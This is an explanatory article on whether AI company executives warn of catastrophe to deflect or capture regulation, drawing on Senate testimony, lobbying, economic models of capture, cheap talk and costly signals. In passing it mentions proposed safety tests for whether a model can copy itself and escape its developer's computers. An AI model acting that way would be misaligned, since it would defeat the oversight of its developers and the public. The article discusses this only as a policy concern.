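# Do AI executives warn of future catastrophe in order to avoid regulation today?

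## What are AI executives accused of?

Since 2023, the heads of several leading artificial intelligence companies have publicly warned that the technology they are building could escape human control or even cause human extinction. Over the same period, their companies, investors or trade associations have opposed many proposed AI laws. Critics accuse the executives of talking about a distant catastrophe to escape rules on what AI does now, or to obtain rules that only a large company can afford to follow. Defenders reply that the fear is sincere, and that the companies differ too much for one accusation to fit them all.

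Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers mass death or very large damage, even if it falls short of extinction. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, deepfakes, fraud, harm to children, surveillance and military use. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws often define it by the computing power used to train it.

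Most of the argument concerns six companies. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory; Demis Hassabis was its chief executive in 2023 and is now its chair. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sells its own AI products. Meta owns Facebook and also develops AI models. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

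### The hearing and the statement of May 2023

The dispute took shape within two weeks, about six months after ChatGPT's release. On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry.

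Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed three, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers. Independent experts would then audit the results. Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was vaguer. In it he suggested "licensing or registration requirements", and registration might mean only notifying the government. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large corporations coming before senators to "plead with us to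 regulate them".

When Senator Mazie Hirono had trouble imagining a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, Altman told her that the licence was "not for what these models are capable of today". He had in mind future artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. He wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and to be lighter for start-ups and for open-source projects, whose models anyone may download and modify. He thought the simplest dividing line was the amount of computing power behind a model, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as being able to help create new biological agents.

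Altman also discussed present concerns. He endorsed independent testing with published scorecards, labels on AI-generated images and a right for users to keep their data out of training, and he called the manipulation of voters one of his greatest concerns. When Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and asked for his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that he had not answered, and Altman then said that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". Someone who wanted the hearing to focus on catastrophe would not have behaved this way. But agreeing with senators about labels and scorecards required no sacrifice from him, and he rejected a six-month pause in training more powerful models, which an open letter had proposed that March.

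Both accusations that critics would later make came up in the same hearing, when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said that American industry might fall behind China, and that the rules might impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Marcus added regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act, little changes, and the cost of compliance keeps "the little players" out. Montgomery added the danger of failing to hold companies accountable for the harms "they're causing today". Marcus, though suspicious of the industry, also told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious from where he sat.

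Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and senior people at Microsoft. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Whatever the executives' motives, they did not invent the worry. The signatories listed in the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* include two co-founders of xAI, but also many people with no AI product to sell, among them the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe.

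The sentence contains no proposal, so a signatory did not have to favour a licence, an agency, a pause or any law. The Lead's *Why tech bosses are both pushing AI and warning against it* (2023) pointed out this vagueness, and noted that the company heads who signed had not signed the March letter, which did make a proposal. The statement is therefore much weaker evidence than the testimony of what the executives wanted from governments.

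### Two charges that people run together

Within days of the statement, critics accused AI companies of deflection, which means stressing future dangers to draw attention and rules away from present harms. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told CNN in *Forget about the AI apocalypse. The real dangers are already here* that companies may "get away with the data theft and exploitative practices for longer" if the public and regulators focus on science fiction. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the statement "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

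The charge of regulatory capture came two weeks earlier and is nearly the opposite. Its proponents hold that companies stress danger because they want rules that they can afford to follow and their rivals cannot. After the Senate hearing, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Vice that OpenAI and Google could use licensing to slow down competitors without the money or lawyers to comply. The economist Gans argued that a start-up would need a licence before it could sell a successful product, on criteria that established firms had helped to propose, and that the delay and uncertainty would deter investors.

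People with opposite politics make the charge of regulatory capture. Bender and Baker wanted more regulation of AI companies, while Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, wanted less. Americans for Prosperity used the charge to argue against any licence in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, and Fortune (2023) reported that Gurley used it to defend open-source models. Gurley invests in start-ups, so he has his own interest in the matter. That does not make him wrong, but his motives need scrutiny as well as the executives'.

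Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues point out in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that most commentators on AI have in mind only the model that the economist George Stigler described in 1971, where established firms support strict rules to block newcomers. Later scholars also count weak rules, or none, if industry influence produced them and the public suffers. In that broad sense a successful deflection would also be regulatory capture, but the capture charge refers only to the kind Stigler described.

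Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, none of them then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed whether companies use policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One thought that AI companies had not yet turned their products into a business worth protecting, a reason specific to that time. Another said that when a single training run costs a billion dollars, regulation adds little to the barrier to entry. Seventeen interviews cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that people close to the policy process worried more about weak or absent regulation than about companies using policy against competitors, the most common accusation in public debate.

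The two charges imply different behavior by a company's lobbyists, including on preemption, where a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject.

| Proposal | If the company is deflecting | If the company seeks capture |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for frontier models | Praise in public, then pressure to delay or weaken it | Pressure to pass it, with high fixed costs |
| An exemption for small developers | Little interest | Opposition |
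| Rules on discrimination, deepfakes or children's safety | Opposition | Support, where a large firm can comply more cheaply than a small one |
| Preemption of state laws | Support, even with no federal rules in their place | Support if strict federal rules replace them |

A company could deflect on one bill and seek capture on another, but on any single bill deflection means opposing it and capture means supporting it, so a critic has to choose which to allege. If a critic treats support for a licence as proof of capture and opposition to the same licence as proof of deflection, no lobbying record could refute the accusation. The exemption for small developers is a useful test, because a company that sincerely feared frontier models would also support a licence for them, but would have no reason to extend it to harmless small developers. Altman's testimony on this point is evidence against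 the capture charge, though it shows only what he said. Gans's worry still partly applies, since a start-up that succeeds will eventually grow past the threshold.

### What "near-term regulation" means

Much of the argument also depends on what "near-term regulation" means. The phrase can refer to rules about present harms or to any rule that would take effect soon, whatever danger it addresses. For example, a law might require developers, starting next January, to test frontier models for the ability to help make a biological weapon. That law would be near-term only in the second sense.

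Altman and Montgomery illustrated the difference when they testified at the same hearing. Altman asked for a new agency to deal with systems that did not yet exist. Montgomery wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, including disclosure in elections and tests for bias. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the United States needed a new agency, she said "I don't think so", though she later softened her position when Senator Cory Booker questioned her. Both companies could truthfully say that they favoured regulation, and a critic could have accused either of resisting it. IBM's position was not obviously more public-spirited, since Wei and colleagues list the push for rules on individual uses, instead of on general-purpose systems, among the ways industry steers the agenda.

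A company may support rules against catastrophe and oppose rules on present harms, or the reverse, so we can infer little about its record on one from its record on the other. If executives warn of catastrophe and their companies then fight a law meant to prevent it, they are avoiding regulation but not deflecting attention from present harms.

### Who is speaking

Several kinds of people speak for an AI company or in its interest, and they often disagree. The chief executive testifies and signs statements. Lobbyists meet legislators and their staff, mostly out of public view. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Investors have money in many firms at once. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy", and one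 of the 17 experts said many elected officials took this to mean opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against all rules for general-purpose AI, and two other interviewees thought that the larger member companies had more say over what the associations did. A chief executive can therefore call for a law while an association his company helps fund tries to stop it. Employees are also a separate group from executives. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *AI leaders beg* that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

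Both charges assume that when a company's lobbying conflicts with its executive's speeches, the conflict is planned. It may instead arise because the policy team, the investors and the founder want different things. Critics can fairly easily show that the conflict exists, but they also have to prove that someone planned it, which is much harder.

### Timeline, May 2023 to November 2026

- 16 May 2023: Altman asks the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models.
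- Late May 2023: Altman says that OpenAI might have to leave the European Union if its rules are too strict, as The Lead reported.
- 30 May 2023: Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign the statement on extinction.
- Later in 2023: AI companies make voluntary commitments on safety to the White House, which no law enforces.
- 8 May 2025: Altman tells the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, gives the full exchange).
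- 9 July 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public after US officials give it a green light, according to Fortune (2026).
- 3 September 2026: Altman calls voluntary government review of new models increasingly important, in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes an essay calling for a slowdown and for oversight, and Altman agrees within hours.
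- 29 September 2026: The laboratories sign a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, as VandeHei and Allen recount.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for binding federal law, and Altman argues for shared limits on how capable AI may become.

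## How could a warning about the future protect a company today?

Critics have described five ways a warning of future catastrophe could benefit an AI company now. It could draw attention away from present harms, delay regulation, persuade governments to leave the rules to the industry, advertise the product, or justify rules that hurt competitors. The first two belong to the deflection charge. The last is the capture charge, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A sincere warning could have the same effects, so a benefit to the company is weak evidence of why its chief executive spoke.

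### Displacing present harms

Legislators and journalists have limited time, so the more of it they spend on extinction, the less they have for discrimination or deepfakes. A company gains from this shift if measures against a hypothetical danger cost it less than measures against an actual one. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that reducing bias or energy use takes staff and money, whereas work on extinction would probably consist of white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Calo nevertheless thought that most signatories of the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, some of them his friends, were genuinely worried.

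Similar complaints had begun before that statement. The open letter of March 2023 that proposed a six-month pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter ignored exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted priorities that suited the Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Institute. In May two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), warned against science fiction "dressed up as science".

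Most of these critics attacked an outlook and did not allege a corporate plan. Gebru and colleagues blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future. They distrusted both executives and academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) alleges that AI executives' warnings are a deliberate strategy. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The tobacco executives chose to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings about smoking directly, and "more research is needed" became their standard answer to regulators. Other industries copied them, including Meta and YouTube, whose experts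 argued in litigation in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI executives have found a new method, talking about a larger danger that has not yet happened.

Unlike doubt about the effects of smoking, which weakened the case for regulating cigarettes, a warning that AI could kill everyone strengthens the case for regulating AI. Such a warning helps a company only if it leads to rules that are weaker, or come later, than those the company would otherwise face. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, which he takes as a sign of how new the AI companies' approach is. It could equally be a sign that frightening the public is usually bad for business. He also has no evidence that AI executives held an equivalent of the tobacco industry's Plaza Hotel meeting, and thinks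 it more likely that they noticed the story was working than that they agreed on it in secret.

Several of Kayser-Bril's factual claims need correcting. He writes that executives including Musk called for the moratorium in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. This is fair to Musk, who signed the letter and founded xAI the same year. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, and Altman rejected the pause in testimony to the Senate, so they broke no promise. Kayser-Bril also suggests that the aim was to present the makers of AI as the only people who could control it. But the signatories wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). He attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety published it, and Goudarzi (2023) counted more than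 350 signatories.

Kayser-Bril's best evidence is a change in official language. He found that neither an American government document from 2016 nor a European Commission document from 2021 listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He adds that she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later, but the EU adopted the act in 2024, and the Commission didn't propose loosening it until November 2025.

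The main dispute is over whether attention to one danger takes attention away from another. The editors of *Nature* assumed that it does when they urged readers in June 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called the assumption absurd, since people can worry about two things at once. They added that the risks are connected. If addictive algorithms are damaging mental health, for example, society will find it harder to cope with every other threat. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly argued that work on present problems could help prevent extinction.

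Calo anticipated the reply that we can attend to both present harms and the risk of extinction. He agreed that we can in theory, but wrote that money and attention are finite and that the signatories themselves had asked for reducing the risk of extinction to be a "priority". He is right that a legislature has limited time. But a warning can also prompt legislators to take up AI, and the senators who questioned Altman about licences went on to question him about elections and privacy. Survey experiments have since tested whether people who read such warnings lose interest in present harms.

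### Delay

A company can also support regulation that would apply only to future models. If its chief executive says the serious danger will come with later models, as Altman did in 2023, legislators may plan a rule for models above some level of capability. The company can go on selling its products as before until someone defines that level, finds a way to measure it and sets up a body to do so. When anyone proposes a rule that would apply now, the company can point to its support for the future one.

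In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's 2026 framework for regulating frontier models specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the organisations that would assess models. If Congress passed such a plan, companies could be free of state rules immediately, while their new duties might not take effect until policymakers had established the thresholds, methods and assessors.

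Someone who sincerely feared future models would also want rules in place before they arrived, and would see little point in burdening the harmless ones on sale now. Asking for rules on future systems is therefore weak evidence of stalling. A more revealing test is whether a proposal sets a threshold that regulators can already measure and that existing models cross. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, meets both conditions. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are individual steps of arithmetic. Leading models take about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The rules would therefore apply to Anthropic's current products, although the company also suggested that policymakers could begin with lighter requirements.

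Postponing regulation matters more in AI than in most industries because the technology changes so quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the proposal, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He noted that four years earlier models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that by 2026 they were doing most of the programming at the leading laboratories. If he is right about how slowly institutions move and how quickly models improve, and Congress starts drafting a law only when a dangerous model appears, several more generations of models will come out before the law is ready. His argument counts against any company that asks for regulation later rather than now, including his own.

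### Claims of expertise

Outsiders find frontier models hard to understand, and many of the people who understand them best work for the companies. A government facing a grave danger that it does not understand well may let those people define the tests, draft the law or supervise themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised this worry about Amodei's September essay. He asked whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Twelve days later, the laboratories signed their voluntary accord at the White House.

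Price and Connelly give the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for its booster rockets, foresaw that the seals could fail in the cold and argued for hours against the launch of January 1986. NASA officials objected to their advice, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. So the makers did know best, but the engineers had that knowledge while managers with a schedule to keep made the decision. A government that wants to draw on AI companies' expertise would do well to hear from their technical staff and from outsiders with access to the models, as well as from their chief executives.

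However, executives have not always asked for self-regulation. Amodei warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Anthropic's June proposal would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. The company also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

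David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, is a firmer advocate of self-regulation. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". A government that doesn't expect a catastrophe is probably more likely to leave companies alone than one that does.

The worry about who drafts the law is harder to dismiss, because a company that writes the first draft can choose the definitions even if somebody else enforces them. In October 2026 Sacks complained that an "Anthropic-written" safety bill was circulating in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

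### Advertising

Calo's other explanation was that the warnings are marketing. If AI could end human existence, it must be very powerful, so a business without it may fear being left behind. The same reasoning may persuade a government to hold back on regulation for fear that China will get ahead. The marketing brings in revenue, but only the argument about China could protect a company from regulation.

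Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting to investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion while its chief executive warned the public of serious harm. Both claims would follow from a belief that AI will soon do most of the work that people do. A sincere executive and a cynical one could each make both claims, so making them together is poor evidence of a marketing campaign.

Warning that a product is dangerous is also an odd way to advertise it. A bank that hears a model may escape its developer's control has a reason to keep it away from customers' accounts. EconoTimes reported that after Amodei's latest appeal, the investment firm Wedbush expected no material change in Anthropic's near-term revenue, so it did not foresee a rush of new buyers. That is only one forecast, and a reputation for powerful models might take years to attract customers.

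### Raising rivals' costs

Economists developed the argument behind the capture charge long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1971 Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, proposed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He argued that a powerful industry may want rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not approved a single new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. Companies can also use rules against a rival industry. In the early 1930s, when railways were fighting competition from trucks, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but just 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

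A licence for frontier models would limit entry to the industry in the way Stigler described. But his own evidence complicates the accusation against big AI companies, because he found that politics tends to give small firms more influence than they have in the market. When the American government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket criticised Stigler for overclaiming and for writing as if an industry had a single interest. The AI industry does not have one, since some investors oppose the kind of law that Anthropic requests. According to the same assessment, the United States abolished much of the regulation Stigler had described, including in airlines and trucking, during the 1970s and early 1980s.

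A rule that enriches a company can also have honest supporters. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) gives the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, and was surprised to find that some companies feared he would get rid of costly rules. In the AI debate, researchers who fear extinction would be the Baptists and the companies would be the bootleggers, though an executive may be both.

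A law can still be good if a bootlegger supports it. The economist Sam Peltzman cites the rules for testing new drugs and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Such rules may both make the public safer and burden small firms the most.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when it pays to impose costs on a competitor. The classic way to harm a rival is to cut prices below cost, which loses money now in the hope of profits later. Raising the rival's costs can pay immediately, even if it stays in business, because it produces less and the market price rises. A compulsory product standard, they noted, may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. In their model a dominant firm sells *x* units at price *p* and competes with many small firms. Even if the dominant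 firm keeps its own sales constant, it gains from the tactic whenever

Δ*p* > Δ*C* / *x*

where Δ*p* is the rise in the market price and Δ*C* is the increase in the dominant firm's own total cost. The price rises more when buyers have few alternatives. If they would simply stop buying, the tactic gains the dominant firm nothing.

*Raising rivals fixed costs*, a study from Aston University, points out that Salop and Scheffman modelled variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. An annual AI safety audit is closer to a fixed cost, because it costs much the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million. A small rival that can pay for the audit has no reason to sell less, so the market price stays where it was. A fixed cost therefore helps a large company only if it closes small firms or discourages new ones from starting.

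### A worked example of fixed costs

Sacks made the fixed-cost argument on 30 November 2026, in response to Amodei's call for federal law. VandeHei and Allen report that he described the duties as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He thought the duties would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses were starting to use. The duties might resemble those in Anthropic's June proposal, which would require a developer to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, pay an independent evaluator and run a security programme.

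Suppose all this costs every developer $50 million a year. Fortune reported, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The table compares Anthropic with two imaginary companies. All three have trained a model above 10²⁵ operations, and neither imaginary company spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

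| Company | Annual AI revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost under the thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion | about 0.07% of revenue | about 0.07% |
| Small developer | $100 million | 50% | nothing |
| Developer just over the revenue line | $500 million | 10% | 10% |

Without an exemption, the arithmetic supports Sacks, since few companies could survive giving up half their revenue. Anthropic's proposal avoids this result by applying only when a model passes 10²⁵ operations and its developer either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A developer below both financial thresholds would pay nothing, however large its model. This exemption fits Amodei's earlier statements, since Lawfare noted that he repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies. Civil penalties would also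 depend on a company's worldwide revenue, so they would not be trivial for a large company.

Even with no exemption, Anthropic might gain little. If the small developer closed and all its customers moved to Anthropic, Anthropic would pay $50 million to comply and add $100 million in sales, about 0.15 per cent of its revenue. Google and OpenAI would pay the same $50 million without difficulty. The tactic would be worth far more if it closed hundreds of small firms, or stopped one that would otherwise have become a serious competitor.

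A compute threshold can still fail to protect small firms. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that these thresholds can spare small companies, universities and individual researchers because training a leading model costs millions of dollars. But computing tends to get cheaper, and a threshold written into a statute stays the same until someone changes it. Sacks warned in October that the bill then in circulation would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", and 10²⁵ operations is already only about a hundredth of what the leading models use. His objection is a good one against a law with only a compute threshold, but it is much weaker if Congress also adopts the revenue and spending test.

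An exemption based on size also ends abruptly. In the example, a company whose revenue rises just above $500 million owes a tenth of it, and might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger competitor. Legislators could make the change more gradual by phasing in the duties. They would have less control over customers, who may demand the same independent evaluation from an exempt supplier that the law requires of a large one. A carelessly drafted law could also create a problem for a small firm that adapts another company's large model, by counting the original training computation as the small firm's own.

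Exempting small developers may make the law less effective, too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and customise with few safeguards left in place. If a small company can build a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus, a law that exempts the company does not reduce that danger. An executive might therefore oppose the exemption out of sincere fear of such models, or out of a wish to be rid of small competitors.

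## How can a sincere warning be told from a strategic one?

When an AI executive warns of catastrophe, we can ask whether the executive believes the warning, whether the company gains from it, whether that gain was the reason for it, and whether it is true. Critics and defenders often answer one of these questions and treat the others as settled.

An executive may profit from warning that AI could kill everyone even if he believes it and did not speak for profit. His warning would be strategic, even if honest, if he gave it only when it helped him with a senator. Whether he is honest does not settle whether he is right about the danger. Whether executives gain from such warnings is also harder to establish than it looks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) restates the claim that these warnings distract from present harms as a formal argument, and examines whether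 each alleged effect exists and whether talk of existential risk causes it. For example, technology executives are prominent in debates on AI policy, but they run the companies that make the technology, and might be just as prominent if none had mentioned extinction.

Motive is the hardest to establish because it depends on whether the executive would still have given the warning if it had been bad for business. Nobody can observe that directly, so the best evidence comes from occasions when he could not both act on his stated beliefs and serve his company's interests.

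### Truth and trust

Dismissing a warning because the speaker profits from it is an ad hominem argument, which attacks a claim by attacking the person who makes it. *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, by the philosopher Aikin (2025), explains that the inference fails because a speaker's character does not change whether his claim is true. But it can change how far we should rely on his word. When we accept something on authority, we assume that the authority is competent, sincere and fair to opposing evidence. A conflict of interest weakens that assumption, and Aikin advises looking for confirmation elsewhere before accepting the claim.

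Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, doubts that people make this mistake. He describes a climate scientist who told an audience in 2005 that almost all criticism of climate predictions came from people "with much to lose". The scientist later agreed that he had meant to put his listeners on their guard, though only after Hitchcock suggested this reading. It is likewise reasonable to point out OpenAI's commercial interests, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that AI cannot escape human control.

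Many people with no AI product to sell signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which provides some of the confirmation that Aikin recommends. Confirmation is harder to find for claims about the newest models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in September 2026, pointed out that the laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months in advance. Outsiders cannot check an executive's account of an unreleased model unless the company gives them access, though they can weigh his arguments without trusting him.

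### Cheap talk

Economists have studied what a listener can learn from someone who knows more and may have a reason to mislead. They call a statement cheap talk if making it takes no effort and carries no penalty, even if it is false. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one without knowing how able she is. If Sally wants whichever job suits her ability, the company can ask her how able she is, because she has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able, and the company will learn nothing from her answer.

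Most real warnings fall somewhere between sincere and strategic. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can still convey rough information, and can convey more when their interests are closer.

An invented case shows how this works. Let the danger from AI be a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and suppose that only the executive knows it. The government wants to estimate *t* correctly, while the executive wants it to believe *t* + 0.1. If he gave exact figures he would exaggerate, the government would discount what he said, and he would exaggerate more. But he can honestly say "low" or "high". If the government takes "low" to mean anything up to 0.3, its best estimates are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.3,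 the executive would like the government to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those estimates, so he does not mind which word he uses. Below 0.3 he prefers "low" and above it he prefers "high", so he has no reason to lie. If he wants the government to overestimate by *b*, the dividing line is at

*t* = 1/2 − 2*b*

Once *b* reaches 0.25 the line falls to zero, he says "high" whatever he knows, and the government learns nothing.

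An AI executive could also be biased against warning of catastrophe. If warnings help him sell products or win lenient treatment, he would warn about a harmless model as readily as a dangerous one. But if they scare off customers and bring strict laws, a warning from him is much better evidence that he is worried. People who disagree about how warnings affect business will therefore also disagree about how much can be learned from them.

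Some public statements carry penalties for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where anyone can lie without direct consequences, and disclosure, where nobody can lie, as the two ends of a continuum. Senate testimony is somewhere between them, since a witness who knowingly deceives Congress risks prosecution. But a prosecutor could hardly prove that a witness did not believe his own forecast about future AI, so testimony on this subject is close to cheap talk.

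### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean what he said. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which uses the example of employers who can see an applicant's degree but not his ability. When Spence shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credited him with showing when such signalling works. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that a high cost is not enough, because there must be some reason why less able workers do not get the same degree. In Spence's model, the reason is that able people find education easier.

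The same reasoning applies to a company that pauses the training of a model. Suppose the pause costs it *c*, and the trust it earns by pausing is worth *g*. A sincere executive also values the reduction in danger, at *v*. He will pause if *g* + *v* is greater than *c*, while a strategic one will pause only if *g* alone is greater than *c*. The pause therefore separates the two only when

*g* < *c* < *g* + *v*

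Suppose the pause costs $300 million, the trust it earns is worth $200 million, and the reduction in danger is worth $150 million to the sincere executive but nothing to the strategic one. The strategic executive would lose $100 million by pausing, and the sincere one would come out $50 million ahead. If the trust were worth $400 million, both would pause and an observer could not tell them apart.

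CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes public commitments, where the sender loses something later if it breaks its word, from investments such as testing facilities, where it spends money at the start. A company therefore risks little by making a voluntary commitment to test models if nobody would notice or punish a breach. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the related problem of "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. For instance, a company could announce a pause in training for a month when it had none planned.

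*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It raises two further difficulties. An aggressive state might accept large losses now because it expects far larger gains later, and a state with peaceful aims might change them, especially when its leaders change. Both difficulties also apply to companies. A $300 million pause is cheap for a company that hopes for a large share of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic has described to investors, and a board can replace a sincere chief executive.

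Employees can also give something up to back their warnings. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The resignation is evidence of Coxon's sincerity, but not of what Anthropic's chief executive believes.

### Motivated reasoning

An executive's warning may be sincere but biased. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for supporting evidence without noticing how selective the search is. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, may recall more past successes than failures and sincerely conclude that he will succeed. Kunda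 added that the same person might be able to justify opposite conclusions on different occasions.

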